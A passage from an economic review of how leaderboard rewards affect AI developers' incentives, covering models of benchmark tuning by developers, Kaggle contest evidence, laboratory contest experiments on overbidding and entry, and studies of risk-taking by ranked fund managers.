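If the evaluator does no training, 18 extra training steps are enough to change the rank of at least one model. If the evaluator trains every model for 500 steps, the 14-billion-parameter model scores 91.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model would need another 5,890 steps to match it. If the evaluator trains every model for 3,000 steps, changing any rank would take at least 384,668 more.

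The amount of training an evaluator needs to give each model depends on the rewards. Chen and colleagues estimate that if moving up a rank is worth the cost of 1,000 tuning steps, giving every model about four steps would be enough to remove developers' incentive to overtake one another. A steeper reward requires more steps, but under their fitted curves the number of steps grows much more slowly than the reward.

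The largest of these figures, 384,668 steps, is extrapolated from much shorter training runs, and the fitted curve may not hold that far out. That many steps would mean about 3 million examples, or some 70 passes through WinoGrande's roughly 44,000 problems. Even so, training on 3 million single sentences would not be a large job for a big company. If first place is worth millions of dollars, the cost of computing alone won't deter anyone, so the method has to work by making further tuning useless.

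Tune-before-test has practical limits too. The evaluator has to be able to train every entry, which is difficult when a company doesn't release its model's weights, and an arena has no fixed set of tasks to train on. Chen and colleagues note that the method takes extra computing and makes it harder to separate how well a model generalises from how well it adapts during the evaluation. Developers might also compete to build models that learn unusually fast from a little training, which would be an improvement for some users.

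### Leapfrogging with better models

A similar instability can arise without any tuning. In the game of Raman and colleagues, developers invest in their models' real capabilities and earn their win rate, minus what they spend. The simplest version has two developers. Each unit of investment costs α and adds one unit of quality, and developer 1 wins a vote with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−τ(x_1 − x_2)))

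where x_1 and x_2 are the investments. The larger τ is, the more votes a small lead in quality wins. This is the share formula again, with exp(x) as the performance and τ as the exponent r.

Raman and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium with fixed investments when τ is greater than 4α. Suppose α is 0.1 and τ is 1. When the developers are tied, a small further investment raises a developer's win rate by 0.25 per unit and costs 0.1 per unit, so both want to invest more and no tie can last. A developer that is behind gains more from each unit as it gets closer to the leader, so it does best either to invest nothing or to catch up completely.

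The only remaining possibility is that one developer invests and the other doesn't. The best investment against a rival that invests nothing is 2.06, which wins 89% of the votes. But the rival can then invest 4.13 and win 89% itself, raising its payoff from 0.11 to 0.47, so this is not an equilibrium.

If τ is below 4α in this example, the outcome is stable but not good, because neither developer improves its model. A further unit of investment never earns back its cost. For a stable outcome in which developers invest, the returns to investment have to diminish.

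Raman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if returns diminish fast enough compared with how sharply votes respond to quality. If an investment of x produces a quality of k · ln(1 + x), the condition is kτ ≤ 1. Here kτ corresponds to r in the share formula, with 1 + x as the performance, so a proportional split (r = 1) is exactly at the limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and equal entrants in Tullock's contest have a fixed equilibrium at any r up to 2.

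Both games can lack a fixed equilibrium. Users get a better model each time developers overtake each other by improving capability, but they gain little when developers get ahead by spending money on tuning to a single test. The lack of an equilibrium is therefore not enough to show that rewards are too steep.

### Entrants who can do both

*On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contests like those on Kaggle, a site where companies and researchers post prediction problems and pay prizes for the most accurate solutions. Entrants choose between two kinds of work. *Creative effort* includes inventing a method or using knowledge of the problem to prepare the data. *Mechanistic effort* means applying standard tools and trying out settings until the score goes up.

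They use the ImageNet Challenge, an image-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, as an example. Contestants could gain a little accuracy by adjusting and combining known methods. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a new kind of neural network and finished more than 10 percentage points ahead of second place, and researchers built on that design for years. The organisers wanted new methods like this one, but the accuracy score also rewarded small improvements to known methods.

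In the April 2026 version of the model, an entrant's expected score is

μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b)

where a is creative effort, b is mechanistic effort and θ is ability. Both kinds have diminishing returns. Able entrants get more out of creative effort than others do, while mechanistic effort helps everyone equally. The actual score varies around μ by chance, and each entrant knows its own ability but not its rivals'. Entrants receive a prize for their rank and also a private benefit that grows with their score, such as a better reputation. The host benefits only from creative effort.

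The following example shows why weaker entrants favour mechanistic work. Let creative effort add θ · ln(1 + a) to the score and mechanistic effort ln(1 + b), with effort in weeks. A weak entrant has θ = ½ and a strong one has θ = 2. Each divides its time so as to get the highest score:

| Weeks worked | Weak entrant: creative | Weak entrant: mechanistic | Strong entrant: creative | Strong entrant: mechanistic |
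|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

At the start, the weak entrant gains twice as much from mechanistic work as from creative work. It turns to creative work only after a week, when the easy mechanistic gains are gone. The strong entrant starts with creative work.

Qiu and colleagues define benchmark hacking as a contest leading an entrant to do more mechanistic work, and no more creative work, than it would have done without a prize. Suppose the weak entrant would have worked for half a week without a prize, all of it mechanistic. If a prize leads it to work for one week, still all mechanistic, it is hacking. If a larger prize leads it to work for four weeks, one of them creative, it is not hacking under this definition, even though it does six times as much mechanistic work as it would have done without a prize.

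This explains their main result in favour of steep rewards. They prove that more skewed prizes lead entrants of every ability to aim for a higher score, and that fewer entrants hack. They summarise this in the conclusion of the April version as more creation and less mechanization. But in their model, an entrant who does both kinds of work does more of each when aiming higher, so steeper prizes increase both innovation and tuning. For example, the strong entrant in the table does no mechanistic work in a one-week effort but does a week of it in a four-week effort.

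### What "more skewed" covers

The proof also doesn't cover the comparison that matters most to a sponsor with a fixed budget. Qiu and colleagues call one set of prizes more skewed than another only if every gap between the prizes for adjacent ranks is at least as large. In their example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are more skewed than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3.

The theorem doesn't apply to a comparison between a single prize of 100 and prizes of 60 and 40 when there are three entrants. The step from second place to first is 100 under the single prize and 20 under the split, while the step from third to second is 0 and 40, respectively. Each scheme has the larger step in one of the two cases, so neither counts as more skewed.

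The same is true whenever two schemes divide the same amount of money differently and pay nothing for last place, because the sponsor has to spend more to make one step larger without making another smaller. So the theorem covers adding money to the top prize and moving money to the winner from a payment that everyone receives. A sponsor can't use it to determine whether winner-take-all draws more creative effort than a graded division of the same pool, and it doesn't cover proportional rewards.

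### When mechanistic work becomes cheap

In a September 2026 revision, Qiu and colleagues add AI tools that make mechanistic work more productive. If the tools are good enough, entrants of every ability give up creative work. Strong and weak entrants can then reach a given score with the same effort, so scores no longer distinguish them. With less capable tools, strong entrants still do creative work and score higher, and weaker entrants are still the ones who hack.

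In the example above, suppose AI makes mechanistic work ten times as productive, so that it adds 10 · ln(1 + b) to the score. Even the strong entrant should now spend its first four weeks entirely on mechanistic work. A prize that raises its effort from one week to four therefore adds no creative work, whereas the same increase added two weeks of it before. Over this range, entrants behave like the developers in Chen and colleagues' game, who can only tune, so a steeper reward leads only to more tuning.

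Qiu and colleagues recommend contests that consist mostly of creative work and have more sharply skewed rewards. The first recommendation seems safer than the second, because skewed rewards help in their model only when at least some of an entrant's extra effort goes into creative work. Redesigning the task is meant to ensure this.

### The evidence from Kaggle

For the April version, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 26 Kaggle contests. They couldn't observe effort directly, so they inferred it from how each contestant's scores changed between submissions. They took a steady rise as a sign of creative effort and erratic scores as a sign of mechanistic effort. The measure is rough, because patiently searching through settings can also produce a steady rise.

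This version did test reward skew. Qiu and colleagues didn't know how each contest divided its money, so they classed a contest as skewed if it had three prizes or fewer. They report that skewed contests had higher scores and steadier improvement. They estimate that having three prizes or fewer raises the final score by 36 to 38 percentage points for the groups of contestants they show, although scores typically lie between 60% and 95%, a range of only 35 points.

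An effect of that size isn't credible, and the method can't establish one. The regression gives each contest its own baseline because some problems are harder than others. That baseline also absorbs everything else a contest's entrants share, including the number of prizes. The regression can show whether experienced and inexperienced contestants respond differently to the number of prizes, but not whether fewer prizes make contestants in general do better.

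For the September revision, they instead analysed the code in nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants had made public, covering 1,355 pairings of a contestant with a contest. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, split each script into techniques and labelled each one creative or mechanistic. A technique was mechanistic if any data scientist with the same data, and no knowledge of the contest, would write it as a default first move. The larger GPT-4.1 then checked the techniques labelled creative. Its labels matched 63% of the time and were used where the two models differed.

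| Average number of techniques | Creative | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Expert contestants | 1.87 | 15.95 |
| Other contestants | 0.85 | 12.92 |

After allowing for differences between contests, experts used 0.41 more creative techniques than other entrants and about the same number of mechanistic ones. This fits the prediction that able entrants do more creative work. Experts also scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average. But mechanistic techniques made up about 90% of the techniques experts used and 94% of those everyone else used, so the groups' mix of work differed less than the simple version of the theory might suggest.

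Each additional creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 percentage points higher, and each mechanistic one with a score 0.05 points higher. Experts seemed to gain an extra 0.44 points from each creative technique, as the model assumes, but the evidence for this is weak (p-value between 0.05 and 0.1). The techniques themselves may not have caused these differences. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that contestants also differ in subject knowledge and access to powerful computers, which could affect both their methods and their scores.

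The September tests examine whether ability goes with higher scores and more creative work, and whether creative work helps able contestants more than others. They don't examine reward skew. They also don't measure benchmark hacking as Qiu and colleagues define it, because that would require knowing how the same people work when there is no prize. The regression on techniques covers only 1,308 entries, all with published scripts, or about 3% of the 46,766 in the regression on scores. People who publish their code may also work differently from those who don't.

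### Which assumptions matter

The models differ mostly in what a developer can achieve with extra effort. Chen and colleagues allow only tuning to the benchmark, so any effort that a larger reward attracts is wasted from the user's point of view. Raman and colleagues allow only real improvement, which makes the same effort useful. Qiu and colleagues allow both, and their result depends on each entrant's ability and on how productive mechanistic work has become. A developer planning the next six months of work is closest to Qiu and colleagues' entrants, while one with a finished model and two weeks until release is closer to Chen and colleagues' developers.

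Chen and colleagues assume exact scores and known rivals, leaving noise and uncertainty about competitors to future work. Under these assumptions, a developer can be certain of overtaking a rival with a tiny bit of extra tuning. Noisy scores would weaken the incentive to tune further, as luck does in Lazear and Rosen's tournaments, and a fixed equilibrium with some tuning may then exist. Chen and colleagues also give each developer a single model to rank, which rules out entering several near-copies.

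None of the three groups compares winner-take-all directly with a proportional split of the same prize when developers can tune. Suppose, for example, that two models score 60 and 58, the pool is 100, and each extra point costs 1. Under winner-take-all, the developer in second place can win 100 by spending slightly more than 2 if the leader spends nothing. In equilibrium, both developers randomise their spending and together spend 98 on average. Under a proportional split, one more point would earn the second-place developer only about 0.43, less than it costs, so neither spends anything. The pool would have to exceed about 232 before either developer gained by tuning.

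But the proportional split discourages real improvement just as much. If a point of general improvement also costs 1, neither developer will pay for it, while under winner-take-all they might spend some or all of the 98 on better models. Under both rules, a point earns the same reward whether it comes from tuning or from general improvement. A sponsor who wants more improvement and less tuning has to change how much each costs or how much each adds to the score, for example with tune-before-test or with tasks that standard methods can't solve.

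## Laboratory contests: how hard people compete for one prize and for shares

The equilibria of contest theory assume that entrants calculate correctly and care only about money. To find out whether people behave this way, economists pay students to compete for small prizes in a laboratory. In most of these experiments, effort is a number that the student chooses and pays for, and higher numbers cost more. Researchers don't rely on real competitions alone because an outsider sees only a competitor's performance, which mixes effort with ability and luck (Sheremeta, 2018, *Experimental Research on Contests*). In a laboratory, they can record the effort itself and compare it with the equilibrium.

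### Three rules, the same students

For their 2020 experiment, Cason and colleagues recruited 144 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student played 20 rounds under winner-take-all, 20 in a lottery contest and 20 under proportional sharing, in an order that varied between sessions. The computer drew new pairs every round. Each student started a round with 100 francs, the experiment's currency, and chose an effort from 0 to 100. The pair competed for a prize of another 100 francs. Costs and luck worked as in their model above. Half the students faced the lower level of luck (low noise) and half the higher (high noise). After each round, both students saw each other's effort, luck and earnings.

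Six of the 60 rounds, picked at random, were paid out in dollars at 40 francs to the dollar, so a prize was worth $2.50 in those rounds. The payoffs below exclude the starting 100 francs.

| Rule | Noise | Equilibrium effort | Average effort | Equilibrium payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | Low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Winner-take-all | High | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
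| Lottery | Low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Lottery | High | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Proportional | Low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Proportional | High | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

Students put in more effort than the equilibrium predicts in the lottery (48% more at both noise levels) and under proportional sharing (31% to 36% more). They didn't under winner-take-all, where their effort was within about a point of the equilibrium with high noise and 12% below it with low noise. Winner-take-all still drew the most effort and left students with the lowest payoffs, but the theory predicts this even for people who calculate correctly, so these results don't show that winner-take-all makes people compete irrationally.

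The gap in effort between the two rules was also smaller than theory predicts. With low noise, equilibrium effort is about twice as high under winner-take-all as under proportional sharing, but students' effort was only 38% higher. With high noise, the predicted gap was 61% and the actual gap was 21%. A sponsor who relied on the equilibrium figures would overestimate how much extra effort winner-take-all produces.

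Costs rise with the square of effort, so where students overbid, their spending exceeded the equilibrium level by a larger percentage than their effort did. Each pair received 100 francs in total, so an average payoff of 27.1 means that students spent an average of 22.9, compared with 12.0 in equilibrium. By the same calculation, students in the low-noise lottery spent 30.3, about two and a half times the equilibrium amount, while under winner-take-all they spent 43.3, compared with 50 in equilibrium.

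Students in the same session affect one another, so Cason and colleagues treated each session of 12 as a single observation, which left six observations for each noise level. The lottery drew more effort than proportional sharing in all six sessions at both levels, since their p-value of 0.03 isn't possible otherwise. More noise reduced effort under every rule, as theory predicts, though the drop under proportional sharing was small enough to be due to chance.

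Proportional sharing also spread payoffs much more evenly. With low noise, the standard deviation of payoffs was 16.5, compared with 47.1 under winner-take-all. Cason and colleagues conclude that winner-take-all suits a sponsor who wants effort, while proportional sharing suits one who cares about entrants' welfare or inequality between them.

### Competing for nothing

People may overbid partly because they enjoy winning. To measure this, Cason and colleagues gave each student another 100 francs and held a winner-take-all contest with a prize of 0. The students knew the prize was 0 and that they would learn whether they had won. Anyone who cared only about money should have chosen an effort of 0, but almost 60% chose more.

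That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because about 23% of students chose an effort of 10 or less, which costs at most 1 franc, or 2.5 cents. About 35% chose more than 10, including 15 students who chose more than 60. In the contests for real prizes, those 15 put in about 9 points more effort than the others under either rule.

The wish to win therefore seems real, but it can't explain most of the overbidding, because students who spent nothing on the empty prize overbid too. Their effort in the lottery was roughly 45, which was 3.7 points below the average but still far above the equilibrium of 31 to 35.

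The test may also measure things other than a love of winning. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, points out that students may feel obliged to spend something because the experimenter has asked them to choose an amount. Students who misjudge how much to spend on a real prize may also do so when the prize is worth nothing.

Attitudes to risk make overbidding harder to explain. Cason and colleagues offered each student 15 choices between a certain $1 and a chance of winning $3, with the chance rising from one choice to the next. Someone indifferent to risk would take the certain dollar in the first seven choices. More than 60% of students took it more than eight times, so most were risk-averse. The risk-averse students put in less effort than the others, by 5.7 points in the lottery, 3.7 under winner-take-all and 3.2 under proportional sharing.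 The evidence for a difference is weakest under proportional sharing. Risk aversion can help explain why some students spend less than others, but by itself it would lead to underbidding in the lottery.

### Mistakes pull effort towards the middle

Many students may choose badly. In a 2011 experiment that Sheremeta describes in the review, groups of four competed in a lottery for a prize of 120. The equilibrium effort was 22.5 whether students could spend up to 60 or up to 40, so the limit shouldn't have mattered. But students averaged 29.3 with the higher limit and 21.0 with the lower one, close to the 30 and 20 that someone choosing completely at random would average.

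The same tendency could explain much of the 2020 experiment's results. The middle of the range was 50, and average effort was above the equilibrium when the equilibrium was well below 50, but below it when the equilibrium was 70.7. Cason and colleagues suggest that effort under winner-take-all may have been low because of a bias towards the midpoint, or because students saw random multiplication of their effort as especially risky. Earlier experiments with this type of contest added a random amount to effort instead of multiplying it, and usually found effort at or above the prediction.

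Such mistakes cost little, so students have little reason to correct them. In a lottery with four entrants and a prize of 100, each entrant's equilibrium effort is 18.75 and expected profit is 6.25. An entrant who doubles that effort while the others keep theirs unchanged still expects a profit of 2.5. This drop of 3.75 in expected profit is hard to notice when each round pays either 100 or nothing.

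Under proportional sharing, entrants can see how their effort changes their share, which should make learning easier. Sheremeta's review reports a test of this by Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, who varied the prize rule and the cost of effort while keeping the equilibrium the same. Effort was closer to the equilibrium under proportional sharing than in the lottery for a single prize, and moved towards it over time. It was closer still when costs rose steeply, which makes overbidding more expensive.

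Overbidding also rose with the number of players. Lim and colleagues, whose results are also in the review, found overbidding of 30% in lotteries with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. In equilibrium, nine players would together spend about 89% of the prize, so spending 230% more than that comes to nearly three times its value.

### Overbidding in other experiments

Students overbid significantly in 28 of the 30 lottery experiments that Sheremeta reviewed. The median overbidding rate across the studies was 72%, and the rates in those 28 ranged from 10% to 256%. In the two exceptions, students couldn't spend as much as the prize was worth.

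In winner-take-all contests, by contrast, people don't always overbid. Sheremeta's review notes that average effort in Lazear-Rosen tournaments is usually close to the predicted level. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024), a more recent survey, also finds that people don't necessarily overbid in these tournaments. In all-pay auctions, people overbid when there are more than two bidders, but not necessarily when there are two. The lack of overbidding under winner-take-all in the 2020 experiment is therefore fairly normal, though effort below the equilibrium is unusual.

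The 72% figure comes from lotteries, so it is not evidence against winner-take-all leaderboards. If developers behaved like these students, they would be most likely to overbid where chance strongly affects who comes first, as in an arena with few votes.

Experiments differ on whether a lottery draws more effort than proportional sharing. Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues (2013), in *Resource allocation contests*, found that people spent less in a lottery for a single prize than under proportional sharing. In an earlier version of the study, Schmidt, Shupp and Walker (2003), *Resource Allocation Contests*, 44 students competed in groups of four for a prize of $72. Each had $20 to spend on tickets at 25 cents each. In equilibrium, each would buy 54 tickets. Students bought 37.6 on average in the lottery and 44.4 under proportional sharing, but the difference between the two rules was not statistically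 significant.

The design probably explains why these students underbid. With a limit of 80 tickets, the equilibrium was above the midpoint of 40, and both averages were near 40. Each student also made only one decision per rule, so none could learn from the results. The tight limit kept mistakes from raising spending much, so caution may have had more influence. Shupp and colleagues found that attitudes to losses helped predict spending in the lottery, where losing money is likely, but not under proportional sharing.

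Proportional sharing came closer to the equilibrium than the lottery in both this study and the 2020 experiment, although students were below it in one and above it in the other. In *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) also found that average spending under proportional sharing settled at the equilibrium, depending on the feedback players received. Proportional sharing is therefore more predictable than a lottery, but whether it draws less effort seems to depend on the budget and on how often people play.

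Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the 30 lottery studies. They found that people overbid more when they played only once and when there were more players. Overbidding rose with budget size up to a point, then fell, perhaps because people with plenty of money care less about the prize. These patterns come from only 39 group averages in five Western countries, and Chowdhury and Marini warn that the data fall short of good practice for a meta-analysis.

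### Who enters at all

The students in the 2020 experiment had to compete. In their 2010 experiment, Cason and colleagues let students decide whether to enter a contest, and gave them a real task, adding sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes. A student could earn 40 cents for each correct answer or compete for $20 against three people who had done the task earlier. Before deciding, the student saw how many sums those three had solved when paid per answer.

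Each of the 69 students made three decisions under winner-take-all and three under proportional sharing. Cason and colleagues chose the opponents so that some groups were weaker than the student, some were stronger, and some included a "superstar", one of the best performers from the earlier sessions.

| Opponents | Entered under winner-take-all | Entered under proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|
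| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| Group with a superstar | 7% | 51% |
| All groups | 41% | 62% |

Only the best opponent matters under winner-take-all, and almost nobody entered against a superstar, who solved 22 sums on average, compared with 16.4 for the best member of a stronger group. Under proportional sharing, a contestant's share depends on the opponents' total. Groups with a superstar averaged 11.5 sums per person, compared with 14.1 for stronger groups, so students were more willing to face the superstar.

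Entrants solved 1,509 sums in total under proportional sharing, 40% more than the 1,077 solved under winner-take-all. The whole difference came from more people entering, not from each one working harder. The average entrant solved one sum fewer under proportional sharing, because that rule also attracted weaker students. When Cason and colleagues assigned 24 other students to both contests, they averaged 13.6 sums under proportional sharing and 13.4 under winner-take-all.

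These results don't necessarily conflict with the 2020 experiment, where winner-take-all drew more effort. Students who choose a number from a cost table can easily choose a lower one, but students with five minutes to add up numbers may well work as fast as possible under any prize rule.

The 40% figure also leaves out the work of people who stayed out of the contest and took the payment per answer. With their sums included, the totals are 2,580 under proportional sharing and 2,517 under the single prize, a difference of 2.5%. Proportional sharing mostly moved work into the contest and barely increased the total. That is useful to a sponsor who wants more people working on a neglected problem, but makes little difference to an employer who benefits from all of the work.

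Students entered too often under both rules. Cason and colleagues estimated what each student could expect to earn, and judged by those estimates, 36% of entries were mistakes, compared with 8.5% of decisions to stay out. These mistakes don't explain why there were more entries under proportional sharing (129) than under winner-take-all (85). The study's figures imply that if everyone had chosen correctly, there would have been 98 entries under proportional sharing and 56 under winner-take-all, which is about the same gap.

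Other experiments confirm that a strong rival discourages weaker entrants in lotteries and all-pay auctions as well as in tournaments. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the effect is larger for weaker contestants than for stronger ones. Offering several prizes may help counter this effect. Cason and colleagues cite a maze-solving contest by Freeman and Gelber in which people achieved more in total with several prizes than with one. Helping weaker contestants can also work. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a tournament among schoolchildren in which extra training for disadvantaged children raised overall performance.

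### From students to AI developers

Laboratory contests are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Sheremeta's 2018 survey finds that most of the theory's directional predictions hold even though people overbid. Effort rises with the prize and falls with noise, and weaker entrants try less hard against stronger ones. These effects have appeared with many groups of students and in several kinds of contest, so it is reasonable to expect them among companies too. The amount of overbidding is much less likely to be the same among companies, because it varies with the budget, the number of players and the feedback.

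Companies may make fewer mistakes than students. A developer deciding on a training run costing millions of dollars can have staff work out the likely return, while a student in the 2020 experiment was competing for $2.50. But the students had 20 rounds under each rule and saw the results at once. A developer releases far fewer major models and can't see how much its rivals have spent, so it has less chance to learn from its mistakes.

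Developers also face the same rivals for years, whereas most experimenters form new groups each round to prevent cooperation. When two contestants can talk, they usually agree to spend almost nothing, according to Sheremeta's 2013 review. Companies can't lawfully agree to hold back in most markets, but they may learn to expect either restraint or heavy spending from one another.

The same review reports that students spend less in a contest when they have earned their starting money than when the experimenter gives it to them. Start-ups might likewise spend more when competing with investors' money than with money they have earned, but this is a guess.

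A bigger gap is that effort in most of these experiments produces nothing. Students just choose a number, so they face no choice like the one between building a better model and tuning for the benchmark. Students in the 2010 experiment did real work by solving sums, but their score measured exactly what the organisers wanted, so they couldn't raise it in a less useful way. The experiments can therefore help predict how much developers will spend under each rule, but not what they will spend it on.

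The entry results also need adjusting before they apply to AI leaderboards. Students who entered the 2010 contests gave up a guaranteed payment, whereas a developer gives up little by submitting a finished model to a public leaderboard. Weak models may therefore keep appearing in the rankings even if a dominant rival has discouraged their developers. The discouragement would more likely show up earlier, when a developer decides whether to pay for a large training run.

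## Risk-taking, cheating and sabotage in contests among people

In most of the laboratory contests above, students could only decide how much effort to pay for. In other contests, people can also climb a ranking by taking more risk, misreporting their results or sabotaging their rivals. Economists have looked for all three. They have studied risk-taking the longest, because investment funds publish their returns, which can be used to estimate how much risk a fund took.

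### Mutual funds that fall behind

A mutual fund manager invests the pooled savings of many people, and the company that runs the fund charges a percentage of its assets. Investors put most of their new money into the funds with the best recent returns but take little out of the others, so a fund ranked near the top earns the company much more than one in the middle. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, asked whether managers who were behind halfway through the year took more risk to catch up.

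They treated each year as a separate contest among 334 growth-oriented funds and split the funds at mid-year into those above and below the median return. They then compared each fund's volatility (how widely its returns varied) before and after mid-year. Funds that were behind raised their volatility more than funds that were ahead. In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article for the magazine strategy+business, Brown and Starks add that the pattern was much stronger in the last few years of their data, which ended in 1991. They also describe a typical bonus of a full year's salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, half a year's salary for the next quarter, and nothing below the median. Under that rule, a manager in the bottom half near the end of the year has little to lose by gambling.

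The study has no comparison group, because every fund was in the ranking. It also measures each fund's change in risk relative to other funds' changes, so the result would look the same whether the losers gambled or the winners became cautious.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a more basic problem, which was that the original pattern appeared in monthly returns but disappeared in daily ones. Half a year has only six monthly returns but more than 120 daily ones, so daily data measure volatility much more precisely. Monthly figures are also biased if returns on neighbouring days tend to move together. For example, if each day's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous day's, monthly volatility comes out about 21% higher than if the days were unrelated, even though daily volatility is the same. Busse attributes the difference between the monthly and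 daily results to this bias.

Losing funds can also become more volatile without any decision by their managers. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, point out that stocks generally become more volatile after poor returns, so a manager who holds on to falling stocks will seem to take more risk. Karoui and Meier used records of the funds' holdings to help separate such changes from deliberate ones.

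### Leaders who protect a lead

In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), Chen, Hughson and Stoughton argue that only the leader changes strategy. In their model, several managers compete for a single prize over two periods, with a limit on how much risk each can take. All of them start at the limit. In the second period, those behind stay there, while the leader cuts risk only if the lead is large enough. The lead has to be larger when there are more rivals, because one of them is more likely to get lucky.

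They tested this on daily fund data from 1999 to 2022, comparing funds with the same investment style. Inflows rise markedly above the 80th percentile of performance, so they counted funds above that point at mid-year as leaders. Leaders reduced their annualised volatility by 0.42 percentage points compared with funds in the middle. A fund whose return was 10% ahead of the 80th percentile reduced its volatility by 6.31%, and leaders made larger reductions when less of the year remained.

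But the trailing funds cut their risk too, by 0.34 points, which neither the older theory nor the new model predicts. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton suggest that the managers of these funds feared losing their jobs. A simple winner-take-all contest has no such penalty for finishing last. The average difference between leaders and trailing funds, which Brown and colleagues had set out to measure, was only about 0.08 points.

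Risk-taking also depends on which funds are ranked against each other. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences*, a study of British funds, finds that mid-year winners raised their risk in rankings within a single company's family of funds, while mid-year losers did so in rankings across a whole market segment. Together, the fund studies therefore give fairly good evidence that funds far ahead play safe, but only weak evidence that funds behind gamble.

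### Shared and separate gambles

A laboratory experiment can control who is ahead and what each gamble pays. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied two contestants who simultaneously choose between a safe and a risky strategy. In their model, the choice depends on the size of the lead and on how strongly the outcomes of the contestants' risky strategies are correlated.

Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead and the trailing contestant takes a gamble that changes their score by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The leader wins 69% of the time by playing safe, but only 64% by taking a similar gamble with an unrelated outcome. If the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, however, gambling gives the leader an 87% chance, because both scores mostly rise and fall together and the gap between them changes little. The trailing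 contestant would then rather avoid the shared gamble, so each contestant has a reason to be unpredictable.

The subjects mostly behaved as the model predicts. The test compared their behavior only with the theory, not with that of people paid under another rule. It therefore shows that people can respond sensibly to a tournament, but not that a tournament makes them take more risk. It does suggest that a leading AI developer may copy a rival's risky bet on a new training method to protect its lead.

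### A ranking with no prize attached

AI leaderboards often pay nothing directly. The closest experiment to that situation is *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2016). They recruited 204 professionals who regularly made investment decisions and had worked in the industry for an average of 11 years, and set up a mobile laboratory in conference rooms.

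Each participant started with €90 and made eight investment decisions. A safe asset returned 1.5% per period. A risky asset returned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. Both figures for the risky asset came from 20 years of German stock prices. Participants could invest between 0% and 200% of their wealth in the risky asset, borrowing anything above 100%. At the end, each had a 20% chance of receiving the money.

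Kirchler and colleagues put the participants in groups of six and assigned the groups at random to one of three conditions:

- In the baseline, participants saw only their own results and their pay depended only on their own final wealth.
- In the ranking condition, pay worked in the same way, but after each period everyone saw an anonymous table of the group's wealth and their own place in it.
- In the tournament condition, participants saw the same table and it determined their pay. The top three received a half, a third and a sixth of the group's total wealth, and the bottom three got nothing.

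They also ran the experiment with 432 students at a third of the stakes. The table below shows the average percentage of wealth invested in the risky asset, and how much that percentage rose with each lower place in the ranking.

| Condition | Professionals: in risky asset | Professionals: change per place down | Students: in risky asset | Students: change per place down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.8% | −2.8 (not significant) | 74.0% | +1.0 (not significant) |
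| Ranking | 104.1% | +5.7 | 76.9% | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Tournament | 110.8% | +7.8 | 104.5% | +10.5 |

Among professionals, showing the ranking mainly affected those who were behind. Participants in first place invested about 95% whether or not they saw it. Those in the bottom three invested between 116% and 120% when they saw the ranking, around 30 percentage points more than participants in the same places who didn't see it. Investing 120% instead of 95% raises the standard deviation of a period's return from about 15% to 19%, and the expected return from 3.5% to 4.0%.

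People in every condition took more risk after losing money, which could be mistaken for a reaction to rank without a baseline for comparison. The change per place was 8.5 points higher with the ranking than in the baseline. That difference is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tying pay to the ranking seemed to have little additional effect on the professionals. The difference between the ranking and tournament conditions could easily have been due to chance, but with only 84 and 72 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The students responded to the ranking only when it determined their pay, and then those who were behind reacted at least as strongly as the professionals.

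One explanation is that professionals care more about winning. On average, they rated the importance of being the best at what they do at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for students. Professionals who rated it one point higher put about 10 points more in the risky asset on average, but there was no clear difference among students. Only 102 professionals answered the question, and people who say they want to be the best may also differ in other ways.

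### What changed with more participants

The published version, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), has 252 professionals in this experiment, and with this larger sample the ranking's effect on average risk-taking is no longer clear. *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2021) reused these data and estimated that professionals put 97.0% into the risky asset without the ranking and 104.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The matching estimates for the first sample were 89.7% and 108.6%, which differ slightly from the plain averages in the table because they allow for earlier returns. Adding 30 people to the baseline and 18 to the ranking condition cut the difference from about 19 points to about 7, which shows how uncertain the first estimate was.

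The effect on those behind held up in the larger sample, where professionals invested 5.1 points more for each place further down, or about 25 points more in last place than in first. Lindner and colleagues write that the difference is more than 30 points, but five steps of 5.1 points add up to only 25.5. The safest reading is that the ranking widened the gap in risk-taking between those ahead and those behind, and may or may not have raised total risk-taking.

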